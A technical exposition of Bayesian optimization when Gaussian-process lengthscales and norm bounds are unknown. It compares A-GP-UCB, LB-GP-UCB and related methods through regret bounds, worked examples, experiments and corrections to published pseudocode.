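A user who fixes the lengthscale ℓ before the first trial may never find out that it is too long. In their 2019 paper on unknown hyperparameters, Berkenkamp and colleagues keep shortening ℓ throughout the run, whether or not the measurements suggest a problem. Eventually ℓ is short enough, and they prove that the search then converges to the best input, as long as ℓ does not shrink too fast.

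This is ordinary optimization. There is no safety threshold, and the algorithm may try any input from the start. A bad trial adds to the regret but does no other harm, so the algorithm can afford to use a wrong model for a while. (A safe learner cannot, because some of those trials may be unsafe.)

The method builds on GP-UCB, the standard optimizer of Srinivas and colleagues, which always tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x). This bound can be high because the predicted value is high or because the prediction is still very uncertain. As long as the bounds are valid, the best input's upper bound is never below its true value, so GP-UCB cannot permanently exclude that input.

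### How a fitted lengthscale hides a peak

The bounds stop being valid when ℓ is too long, and the usual practice of fitting ℓ to the data does not prevent this. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrate the problem by running GP-UCB on a nearly linear function with one narrow peak. The fitted lengthscales were too long, so the upper bound at the peak was lower than values the algorithm had already found, and the algorithm kept measuring a local optimum elsewhere.

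Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) point out in *Beyond Lengthscales* that the usual maximum-likelihood fit approaches the right hyperparameters only if the measurements fill the space uniformly. But an optimizer concentrates its trials where values look high. The concentrated data lead to a long ℓ, which narrows the intervals elsewhere and concentrates the trials further.

Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, built a function on which this is easy to calculate. On the interval from 0 to 1, it is

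f(x) = 2·exp(−(x − 0.1)²/(2·0.1²)) + 4·exp(−(x − 0.9)²/(2·0.01²)),

a broad bump of height 2 at x = 0.1 and a narrow one of height 4 at x = 0.9. Only about 6 percent of the interval lies within three of the narrow bump's lengthscales of its centre. Measurements anywhere else barely register it.

Suppose GP-UCB has found the value 2 at x = 0.1 and has measured roughly 0 at both x = 0.8 and x = 1.0. The broad bump suggests ℓ = 0.1. With β = 2, the model predicts 0 ± 1.19 at x = 0.9, where the true value is 4. The upper bound of 1.19 is below the value of 2 already found, so the algorithm does not try x = 0.9. Further trials near x = 0.1 will not change this, because they give no information about x = 0.9.

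Wang and de Freitas ran a different optimizer on this function, using expected improvement, which picks the trial with the largest predicted average improvement over the best predicted mean. With lengthscales sampled from their posterior distribution, the optimizer had not converged after 60 trials unless it hit the narrow peak by chance. Fitting the lengthscales by maximum likelihood gave the same behaviour.

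### A rule that needs a lower limit on ℓ

In the remedy that Wang and de Freitas propose, the user supplies a lower and an upper limit for each lengthscale, and the algorithm fits ℓ between them by any method. It also counts trials at inputs where the posterior variance was already below the noise variance. Five of these in a row mean that the search keeps measuring inputs it already knows well. The algorithm then cuts the upper limits, so that no lengthscale may exceed half of the longest current limit. (One half is a suggested setting; the theory allows any fraction between 0 and 1.)

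With one input and a starting limit of 1, the limit falls below 0.01 after seven cuts, which take at least 35 low-variance trials. On the two-bump function, this version of the method found the narrow peak. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Wang and de Freitas also used the method to tune a topic model and a support vector machine, and it did at least as well as Spearmint, a popular optimization package.

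The theorem bounds the regret by β_T√(Tγ_T), with the information gain γ_T computed at the lower limit on the lengthscale. The user therefore has to know a lower limit, and the guarantee does not apply if the function belongs to the kernel's RKHS only for lengthscales below it. A very low limit keeps the guarantee but makes the bound very large, because the multiplier β_T contains the product, over all inputs, of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. With four inputs and limits of 0.01 and 1, that product is 10⁸.

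### A-GP-UCB step by step

Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm, A-GP-UCB (Adaptive GP-UCB), needs no lower limit. Ziomek and colleagues describe it as the only solution with theoretical guarantees before their own. It uses two functions of time, g(t) and b(t), which start at 1 and never decrease.

1. Start with a norm bound B₀ = 1 and a lengthscale ℓ₀ equal to the diameter of the domain.
2. At trial t, set ℓₜ = ℓ₀/g(t) and Bₜ = b(t)·g(t)^d·B₀, where d is the number of inputs.
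3. Recompute μ and σ from all earlier measurements, using ℓₜ.
4. Set βₜ = Bₜ + 4R√(Iₜ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). Here R is again the size of the noise, and Iₜ is the information from the inputs tried so far, computed under ℓₜ.
5. Try the input with the highest μ(x) + βₜσ(x), add the measurement to the data and return to step 2.

The function g corrects a lengthscale that is too long, and b corrects a norm bound that is too small. Bₜ includes the extra factor g(t)^d because shortening ℓ can raise the unknown function's norm, as Bull's lemma describes.

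With a fixed kernel, new measurements can only shrink σ. Shortening ℓ can raise σ again between measurements, which makes the algorithm reconsider regions it had stopped trying. In the two-bump example, halving ℓ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises σ at x = 0.9 from 0.59 to 0.98. With β = 2, the upper bound becomes 1.96, just short of the value of 2 already found. But A-GP-UCB also doubles the norm bound when it halves ℓ in one dimension. If the noise term is negligible, β rises to 4 and the upper bound to 3.9, so the algorithm will return to the gap between x = 0.8 and x = 1.0.

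### The regret bound and its proof

Suppose f has norm at most B under some lengthscale ℓ, and the algorithm knows neither number. Let t₀ be the first trial at which g(t₀) ≥ ℓ₀/ℓ and b(t₀) ≥ B/B₀. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ 2B·t₀ + β_T√(C₁·T·I_T), with C₁ = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ).

If the inputs have different lengthscales, the largest of the ratios ℓ₀/ℓ determines t₀.

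The first term covers the trials before t₀. The confidence bounds may be wrong during this phase, so the proof does not use them. Because k(x, x) = 1, the function's values lie between −B and B, so the regret of each trial is at most 2B.

At t₀ the lengthscale ℓₜ is no longer than ℓ. By Bull's lemma, f then has norm at most (ℓ/ℓₜ)^(d/2)·B, which is below Bₜ. The bounds become valid and stay valid, since any later shortening of ℓₜ comes with a sufficient increase in Bₜ. From here the proof follows the standard analysis of GP-UCB:

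1. The chosen input has the highest upper bound of all, so its upper bound is at least as high as that of the best input, which in turn is at least the best value.
2. The true value at the chosen input is at most 2βσ below its upper bound. The regret of the trial is therefore at most 2βσ.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T standard deviations is at most √T times the square root of the sum of the variances. That sum of variances is at most a constant times the information gained.

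A trial can thus have a large regret only where σ was large, and measuring there reduces σ.

The proof carries over two steps from the fixed-kernel case without adjusting them. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound covers all trials simultaneously for a single kernel, but here the kernel changes at every trial. Step 3 adds up variances that come from different lengthscales. Both gaps can be closed for a schedule fixed in advance, without changing which schedules converge. Dividing δ among the trials closes the first and adds about 2 ln t under the square root in βₜ. To close the second, one can split the run into stretches over which t doubles and apply Bull's lemma within each. If g is a logarithm or a power of t, this increases the worst-case bound, where γ_T replaces I_T, by only a constant factor.

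The factor g(t)^d in Bₜ is larger than necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply it to the norm, but in Bull's lemma it bounds the squared norm, so Bₜ = b(t)·g(t)^(d/2)·B₀ would be enough. With four inputs and g = 10, this replaces a factor of 10,000 with 100. The original bound is still valid, but it leads to far more exploration than the proof requires.

### How fast the lengthscale may shrink

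A fast schedule shortens the first phase but makes the second less efficient. With one input, a starting lengthscale ℓ₀ = 1 and a correct lengthscale of 0.1, g has to reach 10. Berkenkamp and colleagues give g(t) = log t as an example of a schedule under which the algorithm converges. It takes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 trials to reach 10, whereas t^0.25 takes 10,000 and √t takes 100.

Regret in the second phase depends on how the information gain grows as ℓ shrinks. For the squared-exponential kernel, the paper's bound on this gain is proportional to g^d(ln T)^(d+1). The factor g^d can be understood by dividing the domain into about g^d cells, each 1/g as wide as the domain. Each cell under the lengthscale ℓ₀/g is a scaled copy of the whole domain under ℓ₀. The information from all measurements together is at most the sum over the cells, so the total grows by a factor of at most about g^d.

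Now let g(t) = t^a and keep b constant, which assumes that B₀ was already large enough. Ignoring logarithms, the second term of the regret bound grows like

g^d·√(T·g^d) = T^(1/2 + 3ad/2).

This is sublinear only if a < 1/(3d). With the tighter factor g^(d/2), the power becomes 1/2 + ad, and the condition relaxes to a < 1/(2d). For one input, the numbers are as follows.

| Schedule g(t) | Trials until g = 10 | Power of T in the bound, factor g^d | Power of T in the bound, factor g^(d/2) |
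|---|---|---|---|
| ln t | about 22,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t^0.25 | 10,000 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| t^0.3 | about 2,150 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| t^0.4 | about 320 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| √t | 100 | 1.25 | 1 |

A power of 1 or more gives no guarantee, because regret can never grow faster than T. So √t loses the guarantee under either factor, though only narrowly under the tighter one. A rough count of trials suggests that the algorithm might actually fail with √t, although losing the guarantee does not prove this. At time t the domain contains about g^d cells of width ℓₜ. To rule out a cell whose values are worse than the best by Δ, the algorithm must measure it about β²R²/Δ² times. With the tighter factor, β² grows like g^d, so the number of trials needed to rule out every cell grows like g^(2d). For √t and one input dimension, that number grows in proportion to t, so the share of trials left for the best point may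 never grow.

The power schedules become much slower as the number of inputs, d, grows. Under the paper's factor, correcting a tenfold error with any admissible power takes more than 10^(3d) trials, which is a million for two inputs and 10¹² for four. The tighter factor reduces these bounds to 10,000 and 10⁸. The logarithmic schedule takes about 22,000 trials whatever the number of inputs, so with three or more inputs it is faster than any admissible power under either factor.

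These limits apply only in the long run, and constants do not affect them. The schedule g(t) = 1 + 2 ln t guarantees convergence just as ln t does, and it reaches 10 after about 90 trials. After 10,000 trials, however, it has divided ℓ₀ by 19, so ℓ is about half as long as it needs to be. The theorem is therefore little help in choosing a schedule for a budget of 50 or 100 trials.

For Matérn kernels, newer bounds on the information gain allow the lengthscale to shrink much faster. With ν = 3/2 and one input, the 2019 bound on γ_T grows like g⁴T^0.4. Since the noise term of β contributes another √γ_T, the regret bound contains γ_T√T, which is sublinear only for a < 0.025. Correcting a tenfold error would take more than 10⁴⁰ trials. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proves a bound that grows only like g^0.75·T^0.25,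 up to logarithms. Together with the tighter norm factor, this bound allows any a below 1/3, so just over 1,000 trials are enough to correct the same error.

There is little room to improve the remaining dependence on T. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) show in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* that for a fixed Matérn lengthscale the power of T, 0.25 in this example, is the best possible. For the squared-exponential kernel, the exact rate is lower than the classical one only by a factor of (ln ln T)^d, so the same powers of t remain admissible.

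### Letting the run set the pace

For realistic budgets, Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the fixed schedule with an adaptive one. The user chooses a reference regret p(t), such as t^0.9, which is the total regret acceptable by trial t. The algorithm estimates its regret under the current hyperparameters and compares the estimate with p(t). Once the search settles on one area, σ at the chosen inputs becomes small and the estimate levels off. When the estimate drops below p(t), the algorithm shortens ℓ and raises B until the two match, which triggers new exploration.

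The function h(t) = b(t)·g(t)^d controls the overall change and never decreases. The user fixes how to divide an increase in h between b and g^d. In the experiments, b − 1 was a tenth of g^d − 1, so h = 2.2 meant g^d = 2 and b = 1.1.

They propose two estimates of the regret. One is the second term of the theorem, with the information gain scaled up by g^d. It is quick to compute but requires knowing how the gain depends on ℓ. The other adds up the trial-by-trial limits from the proof,

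2·Σⱼ βⱼσⱼ(xⱼ₊₁),

including the trial that the algorithm would choose next. Only that last term depends on the new h, so this estimate works for any kernel. However, it cannot anticipate the later cost of a shorter ℓ, and the regret may overshoot the reference before settling below it.

An extreme case that Iwazaki works out shows most clearly why the first estimate levels off. If all T trials use the same input, the information is only ½ ln(1 + T/λ). For λ = 0.01, this is 4.6 after 100 trials and 6.9 after 10,000. In this case the estimate grows only slightly faster than √T, and t^0.9 eventually overtakes it.

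The reference t^0.9 is loose, allowing an average regret of 0.63 per trial over the first 100 trials, 0.40 over the first 10,000, and 0.1 over the first 10¹⁰. Whether these values are large depends on the units of f, so a user who rescales the function should rescale the reference too.

To keep the convergence guarantee, the user also has to cap h(t). Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest capping it with any sublinear function, but that is not enough under their own bound, which grows at least as fast as h√T. The function h must therefore grow more slowly than √T, and more slowly still once the growth of the information gain is included.

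Wang and de Freitas's rule cuts ℓ whenever the uncertainty at the next input falls below a fixed level κ. In the same framework, this amounts to a reference regret of at least κt, which is linear in t. Their algorithm therefore explores too much until ℓ reaches its lower limit, and without such a limit it would never stop doing so.

Many users will still want to fit ℓ, because a fit can pick up large differences between inputs. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe two ways to combine a fit with the schedule:

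- **Capping** uses the fitted lengthscale or ℓ₀/g(t), whichever is shorter.
- **Dividing** uses the fitted lengthscale divided by g(t).

Suppose the fitted lengthscales are 0.2 for the first input and 5 for the second, with ℓ₀ = 1 and g = 2. Capping gives 0.2 and 0.5, so it shortens only the second lengthscale. This is sensible if the fit has missed variation along the second input, but wasteful if the function does not depend on that input. Dividing gives 0.1 and 2.5, which adds exploration in both directions and preserves the ratio between the lengthscales. The theorem covers both methods as long as the fitted values stay within fixed limits, which the user can enforce by truncating them.

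Some earlier methods shorten every lengthscale from time to time by a fixed factor, such as 2. With ten inputs, one step by a factor of 2 can multiply the information gain by 1,024. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend raising the factor to the power 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, which turns 2 into 1.07 for ten inputs. Users who keep β fixed at 2 or 3 can apply the schedule to the lengthscale alone. This still helps the search escape local optima, but the theorem does not cover it.

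### Three experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the adaptive versions on three problems, with inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. By default, they started with ℓ₀ = 1 and B₀ = 2 and set the confidence level to 0.9. Each run began with 2^d random measurements. The prior used to fit lengthscales strongly favoured short values, which should have protected the standard methods against overly long lengthscales. The standard methods used a fixed β, while A-GP-UCB used the theoretical one. They recorded cumulative regret and simple regret, the gap between the best possible value and the best value found so far.

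The first problem was the nearly linear function with the hidden peak, which has norm 2 under a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.1. Each method was run from ten random starts, with t^0.9 as the reference.

| Method | Finds the peak | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB with the true ℓ and B | Yes | Lowest |
| GP-UCB averaging over sampled lengthscales | No, stuck at a local optimum | Grows linearly |
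| Modified version of Wang and de Freitas's rule | Yes | Grows linearly |
| A-GP-UCB, both regret estimates | Yes | Sublinear, above GP-UCB with true values |

The sampled lengthscales were consistently about twice the true value. As in the earlier Gaussian-bump example, no finite norm bound could have corrected an error that large. A-GP-UCB also started from incorrect fitted lengthscales, but it shortened them until they matched the true value. It found near-optimal inputs almost as quickly as GP-UCB with the true hyperparameters, but its cumulative regret was higher because it started without them.

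The modified rule kept exploring and never settled on the good inputs it had found. The comparison with A-GP-UCB is somewhat harsh, because Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the modified rule without the lower limit on ℓ that Wang and de Freitas's theorem requires. If the user only needs one good setting at the end, the modified rule's result was as useful as A-GP-UCB's.

The second problem tested the effect of a wrong norm bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues drew function values from a GP on a grid, interpolated between them with the ℓ = 0.1 kernel and rescaled each function to a norm of 4. They then gave the algorithms B₀ = 0.25, 16 times too small, and turned off all fitting. GP-UCB failed to converge even with the correct lengthscale, because its intervals were too narrow to encourage exploration. A-GP-UCB converged despite starting with the same B₀ and a lengthscale ten times too long.

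The theorem's condition for valid bounds is met only once b reaches 16. But the factor g^d raises the norm bound too. Once g reaches 10, the lengthscale is correct and Bₜ is 2.5·b, so b = 1.6 already covers a norm of 4. The larger-than-necessary factor makes up for part of the error in B₀.

The third problem was the practical task of tuning logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The four inputs were the learning rate, the strength of regularization, the batch size and the dropout rate, and the objective was the error on validation data. Over five random seeds, all methods found near-optimal settings quickly. The fitted lengthscales correctly indicated that batch size and dropout had little effect.

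On this task, A-GP-UCB did not find better settings than the standard methods. Those methods ended up repeating the same inputs, while A-GP-UCB kept exploring, which added regret but gave more assurance that no better setting existed elsewhere. The only evidence that the schedule improves the result therefore comes from the two synthetic problems, where Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately made the standard model wrong. They suggest that maximum-likelihood fits are often good enough when a function varies at a similar rate everywhere.

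The extra exploration continues after ℓ is right, because g keeps growing and A-GP-UCB cannot return to a longer lengthscale that was working well. A later algorithm by Ziomek and colleagues keeps longer lengthscales available alongside shorter ones.

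## Keeping long and short lengthscales in play together

A-GP-UCB can explore far more than it needs to once the lengthscale ℓ is short enough, because it keeps shortening ℓ. With a starting lengthscale ℓ₀ = 1, a correct lengthscale of 0.1 and the schedule g(t) = √t, ℓ is correct at trial 100 but has fallen to 0.01 by trial 10,000. With five inputs, the drop from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on the information gain by 100,000. *Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unbiased Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation* (2023) also argues that lengthscales that only shrink overstate the uncertainty and make the search inefficient.

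Ziomek and colleagues address this with LB-GP-UCB (Length scale Balancing GP-UCB), which adds shorter lengthscales but keeps the longer ones. If a shorter lengthscale does not lead to better values, the algorithm can go back to a longer one. Like A-GP-UCB, it optimizes without a safety threshold.

### How LB-GP-UCB works

The algorithm takes its lengthscales from a fixed list, ℓ₀·exp(−i/d) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where d is the number of inputs. With one input and ℓ₀ = 1, the list starts 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05. With five inputs, each lengthscale is 18 percent shorter than the one before. In both cases, one step down the list multiplies ℓ^(−d), and therefore the bound on the information gain, by e ≈ 2.7.

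At the start, the only active candidate is ℓ₀. Each trial then has five steps:

1. **Pick a candidate.** For each active lengthscale, compute its suspected regret, which is the regret bound that GP-UCB would have if that lengthscale were adequate: √n·(B_ℓ√γₙ + γₙ). Here n is one more than the number of trials that have used this candidate, and γₙ is the information gain under ℓ. The norm bound B_ℓ equals (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2) times the norm bound for ℓ₀. Pick the candidate with the smallest suspected regret.
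2. **Try an input.** Fit the GP with that lengthscale and try the input with the highest upper confidence bound.
3. **Share the result.** Add the measurement to a single data set that all candidates use.
4. **Eliminate.** Drop any candidate whose results are too poor to be consistent with its own regret bound.
5. **Add.** If ℓ₀/g(t) has fallen to the next lengthscale on the list or below it, make that lengthscale active.

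Step 1 is called regret balancing because it keeps all the candidates' suspected regrets close together. Candidate i has a suspected regret of roughly eⁱ√n, if we ignore the slow growth of γₙ with n. To keep these equal, the algorithm uses the second candidate about once for every 7 uses of ℓ₀, the third once for every 55 and the fourth once for every 403. It therefore rarely uses short lengthscales while they bring no benefit.

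Step 4 relies on a property of GP-UCB that if a candidate lengthscale is adequate, the regret of each of its trials is at most 2βσ at the chosen input. Its average measured value, plus the average of 2βσ and a margin for noise, is then an upper limit on the best possible value. Any other candidate's average measured value, minus its own noise margin, is a lower limit, whether or not that candidate is adequate. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the first candidate must be inadequate.

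Suppose the algorithm is run on the earlier function, which has a broad bump of height 2 and a narrow one of height 4. It has used a long lengthscale for 50 trials, mostly on the broad bump, with an average value of 1.9 and an average 2βσ of 0.2. It has also used a short lengthscale for 10 trials, which found the narrow bump and averaged 2.6. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise margins are about 0.07 and 0.16 respectively. The long lengthscale implies that no value exceeds 2.17, but the trials with the short one show that the best value is at least 2.44, so the algorithm drops the long lengthscale.

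Because the candidate lengthscales share their data, the algorithm may start to choose inputs near the narrow bump when using the long lengthscale, before eliminating that candidate. This limits the harm from a wrong candidate, but it also raises that candidate's average and so can delay its elimination.

The elimination test runs only when the algorithm has tried every active candidate lengthscale at least once, so each time it adds a lengthscale, it stops eliminating candidates until it has tried the new one.

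### Errors in the published algorithm

The pseudocode adds the next lengthscale when it is *at most* ℓ₀/g(t), which contradicts the accompanying text. In the text, ℓ₀/g(t) is a suspected lower limit that falls over time, so the algorithm should add a lengthscale when it is *at least* ℓ₀/g(t). With the printed inequality and g(t) = √t, the algorithm would add a new lengthscale at essentially every trial, and g would not affect the pace. The inequality is also reversed in the version for an unknown norm.

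The formula for t₀, the trial at which the first adequate lengthscale enters, also has a sign error. Ziomek and colleagues give the condition as g(t₀) = e^(−1/d)·ℓ₀/ℓ*, where ℓ* is the lengthscale with the smallest valid regret bound. For one input, with g(t) = √t, ℓ₀ = 1 and ℓ* = 0.1, this gives trial 14. But ℓ₀/g(t) does not fall to ℓ* until trial 100, so no adequate candidate can enter before then. With the exponent +1/d, the formula gives a worst case of about trial 739. In this example, the first candidate below 0.1 is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, which enters when √t reaches e³ ≈ 20.1, at trial 404.

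A-GP-UCB would reach the correct lengthscale at trial 100, so the coarse list causes a delay here. With five inputs the list is finer, and the first adequate candidate enters at trial 122.

Finally, the elimination test in the pseudocode subtracts the noise margin from the average of the candidate under test, whereas the proof adds it. This makes the pseudocode's test too strict, so it could drop an adequate lengthscale because of noise. None of these errors affects the idea behind the algorithm, but implementations should follow the proof.

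### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret after T trials is

R_T = O( (t₀ + ι)·B* + (R*(T) + √(T·ξ_T)) · ((ℓ₀/ℓ*)^d · d·ln(ℓ₀/ℓ*) + ι) ), with ι = d·ln g(T).

B* is the norm bound that belongs to ℓ*. The parts of the formula have separate origins:

- **t₀·B\*** covers the trials before an adequate lengthscale enters. No trial can have a regret above 2B*.
- **ι·B\*** covers the trials in which the algorithm drops a candidate. It cannot drop more candidates than it has added, which is about ι.
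- **R\*(T)** is the regret bound of an oracle, GP-UCB with ℓ* from the start.
- **√(T·ξ_T)** is the price of comparing noisy averages. The factor ξ_T grows only logarithmically.
- **(ℓ₀/ℓ\*)^d · d·ln(ℓ₀/ℓ\*)** is the cost of the lengthscales that are too long. There are about d·ln(ℓ₀/ℓ*) of them, and regret balancing can favour each one heavily over the first adequate candidate until the algorithm drops it.
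- **The last ι** reflects the total number of candidates.

This version assumes the user knows the norm bound for ℓ₀. A second version also keeps a list of norm bounds, each e times the previous one, and balances over all pairs of lengthscale and norm bound.

### What it costs not to know the lengthscale

Ziomek and colleagues find that A-GP-UCB's regret bound is larger than the oracle's by a factor of g(T)^d, and LB-GP-UCB's by a factor of d·ln g(T). With g(t) = √t, T = 250 and d = 5, these factors are about 990,000 and 14. If the norm is also unknown, the factors become b(T)·g(T)^d and d·ln g(T)·ln b(T), where b is the schedule for the norm bound.

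Because of the logarithm, the user can choose the schedule much more freely. A-GP-UCB loses its guarantee if g grows as fast as √t, even with one input, whereas for LB-GP-UCB any power of t adds only a logarithmic factor to the oracle's bound. With g(t) = t² and one input, the adequate candidate in the earlier example enters at trial 5 instead of trial 404, while ι at T = 250 rises only from 2.8 to 11.

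However, these factors compare upper bounds, not observed regret, and omit constants that depend on the initial error. For LB-GP-UCB, the omitted constant is (ℓ₀/ℓ*)^d·d·ln(ℓ₀/ℓ*). For A-GP-UCB, including the initial error lowers the factor to (ℓ*/ℓ_T)^d, where ℓ_T is the final lengthscale, because the oracle's bound also increases when it uses ℓ* instead of ℓ₀. This formula assumes the tighter norm factor g^(d/2) described earlier. The table shows the effect for a tenfold overestimate, T = 250 and g(t) = √t.

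| Inputs | A-GP-UCB, published factor | A-GP-UCB, with initial error | LB-GP-UCB, published factor | LB-GP-UCB, with initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 26 |
| 5 | 990,000 | 10 | 14 | 1.15 million |

Including the initial error reverses the ranking. With one input, LB-GP-UCB's factor becomes smaller than A-GP-UCB's only after about 82,000 trials. Even with A-GP-UCB's original norm factor, which could raise its entries to about 6 and 10,000, LB-GP-UCB's entries remain larger. A tighter proof could remove the logarithm from the omitted constant by summing the separate contributions of the long lengthscales, which form a geometric series, but the factor of 10^d would remain.

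A factor of a million is not informative about a run of 250 trials, since no trial can have a regret above 2B*. The theory establishes that LB-GP-UCB is better in the long run and tolerates fast schedules, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is better within a realistic number of trials.

### The lengthscale exponent for Matérn kernels

These comparisons take the information gain to be proportional to ℓ^(−d), whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues had ℓ^(−(2ν+d)) for Matérn kernels. Both bounds are valid, and both start from the same upper bound on the kernel's eigenvalues, which contains the factor ℓ^(−(2ν+d)). Ziomek and colleagues get the tighter bound from a newer theorem that raises this factor to the power d/(2ν+d).

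Even ℓ^(−d) is larger than necessary. Divide the domain into g^d cells, as before, and spread the T trials evenly, which is the most informative arrangement. Each cell then contributes information that grows like (T/g^d)^(d/(2ν+d)), and the sum over all cells grows like

g^(2νd/(2ν+d)) · T^(d/(2ν+d)).

Iwazaki proves this exponent. For ν = 5/2 and five inputs, halving ℓ multiplies the three bounds by 1,024, 32 and 5.7. LB-GP-UCB compares such bounds when it picks a candidate, so an exponent that is too large makes it use short lengthscales too rarely.

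Ziomek and colleagues also give two different powers of T in their bound on γ_T. Their proposition states d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)), but its proof gives d/(2ν+d). The power in the proof is correct, and *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) lists it among current results. For ν = 5/2 and five input dimensions it equals 0.5, so the oracle's regret bound of γ_T√T grows linearly in T, up to logarithmic factors. This analysis therefore doesn't guarantee that either the oracle or LB-GP-UCB converges in that setting.

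### Four test problems

Ziomek and colleagues compared LB-GP-UCB with A-GP-UCB and two ways of estimating ℓ from data: a maximum-likelihood fit after every trial, and an average over lengthscales sampled from the posterior. All methods used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. The two algorithms with guarantees took ℓ₀ from a maximum-likelihood fit to the 10 initial measurements, or 3 on the one-dimensional problem.

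| Problem | Inputs | Runs | Fitted or sampled ℓ | A-GP-UCB | LB-GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear function with a hidden peak | 1 | 20 | Stuck at a local optimum | Finds the peak, higher cumulative regret | Finds the peak |
| Michalewicz, a synthetic function with uneven smoothness | 5 | 10 | Worse than LB-GP-UCB | Worse than LB-GP-UCB | Best on both regret measures |
| CrossedBarrel, a mechanical design task | 4 | 10 | Stuck | Struggles | Performs well |
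| AGNP, a nanoparticle synthesis task | 5 | 20 | Stuck | Finds good settings quickly | Performs well |

The extra candidates added little computing time, because the algorithm fits only one GP per trial. A Michalewicz run took about 181 seconds, compared with 167 for A-GP-UCB, 237 for the maximum-likelihood fit and 3,388 for sampling.

Ziomek and colleagues also checked which lengthscales the methods used on the Michalewicz function. They estimated the right lengthscale, ℓ, by drawing 10,000 random points and fitting ℓ to the best 1 percent, since the function varies most sharply near its optimum. LB-GP-UCB mostly used lengthscales close to this estimate. Maximum likelihood produced longer ones and A-GP-UCB used shorter ones, as the theory predicts.

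Another experiment on the same function compared the schedules t^0.25, t^0.5 and t^0.75 in runs of 250 trials. By the end, these schedules cut A-GP-UCB's lengthscale to about a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-third of ℓ₀, and its results depended heavily on which schedule was used. For LB-GP-UCB, the same schedules allow at most 7, 14 or 21 candidates. It chose similar lengthscales under all three and consistently found good function values. This is the best evidence for LB-GP-UCB, because a user has no good way to choose a schedule in advance.

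The one-dimensional comparison is less informative. Both algorithms used g(t) = max(c, √t), with c large enough to produce at least five candidates at the start. If the five include ℓ₀, c must be at least e⁴ ≈ 55 with one input. A-GP-UCB then starts with a lengthscale at least 55 times shorter than the fitted one, and √t does not exceed c for about 3,000 trials. Any shorter run compares a fixed, very short lengthscale with a fixed set of candidates, so it cannot show the effect of a schedule that shrinks the lengthscale too far. With five inputs, c need only be about 2.2, and √t exceeds it within a few trials.

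### One lengthscale and known noise

LB-GP-UCB uses the same lengthscale for every input, which would not suit a problem like tuning antenna tilt and beamwidth together. Ziomek and colleagues attribute this restriction to a lack of information-gain bounds for unequal lengthscales. But the cell-counting argument also works for cells with unequal sides, and it gives a bound proportional to the product of ℓ₀/ℓ over all inputs. The number of candidates is a harder problem, because five lengthscales for each of five inputs make 3,125 combinations, more than the number of trials in most runs.

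The algorithm also needs to know the noise level. If nearby measurements differ a lot, the lengthscale may be short or the noise may be large, and Ziomek and colleagues know of no method that has a guarantee when both are unknown.

### Choosing lengthscales by their probability

Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, object that LB-GP-UCB depends on known regret bounds, which can be impractical. They start from PE-GP-UCB (Prior Elimination GP-UCB), which Ziomek and colleagues developed for unknown hyperparameters of any type. PE-GP-UCB needs a finite list of models that includes the right one. At each trial, it picks the combination of model and input with the highest upper confidence bound, then drops that model if its accumulated prediction errors grow too large.

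This rule is doubly optimistic because it favours both inputs with high upper bounds and models with wide intervals, such as those with short lengthscales. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani replace optimism with Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model's posterior distribution and tries the input where that function is highest. Their method, HP-GP-TS (HyperPrior GP Thompson sampling), draws a model according to its current probability, then draws a function from that model. It needs neither regret bounds nor an elimination test.

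In one experiment with eight lengthscales between 0.5 and 4, and 500 runs of 500 trials each, PE-GP-UCB had a final cumulative regret of 114. HP-GP-TS had lower regret, close to that of an oracle given the right lengthscale. Using up to 128 lengthscales over the same range did not increase the regret of HP-GP-TS, presumably because neighbouring values are almost interchangeable.

In a test with six kinds of kernel, the elimination methods dropped at most one kernel on average. PE-GP-UCB used the roughest Matérn kernel in more than 96 percent of trials, so it chose the right kernel only about 17 percent of the time, no better than guessing. HP-GP-TS chose the right one 63 percent of the time. The elimination methods can drop only the model they have just used, and they mostly use models with wide intervals, whose predictions rarely fail. A lengthscale that is too short can therefore remain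 a candidate for the whole run.

These results do not show which approach is better when the lengthscale is misspecified. The functions in the synthetic tests were random draws from one of the candidate models, which favours choosing among them by probability. Optimism about short lengthscales is useful on a nearly linear function with a hidden peak, but Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani did not test such a function or include LB-GP-UCB among their baselines.

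The guarantees differ in the same way. HP-GP-TS has a sublinear bound on regret averaged over functions drawn from the candidate models, assuming the models' prior probabilities are known. The proof of this bound corrects errors in an earlier proof for the same algorithm. LB-GP-UCB's guarantee covers any fixed function that satisfies the norm bound.

### Testing lengthscales where they disagree

*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle et al., 2026) applies elimination to rare, severe losses. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. The learner chooses a design and, during testing, also chooses the environmental conditions. A lengthscale that is too long in the environmental direction smooths over the rare conditions that cause the worst losses.

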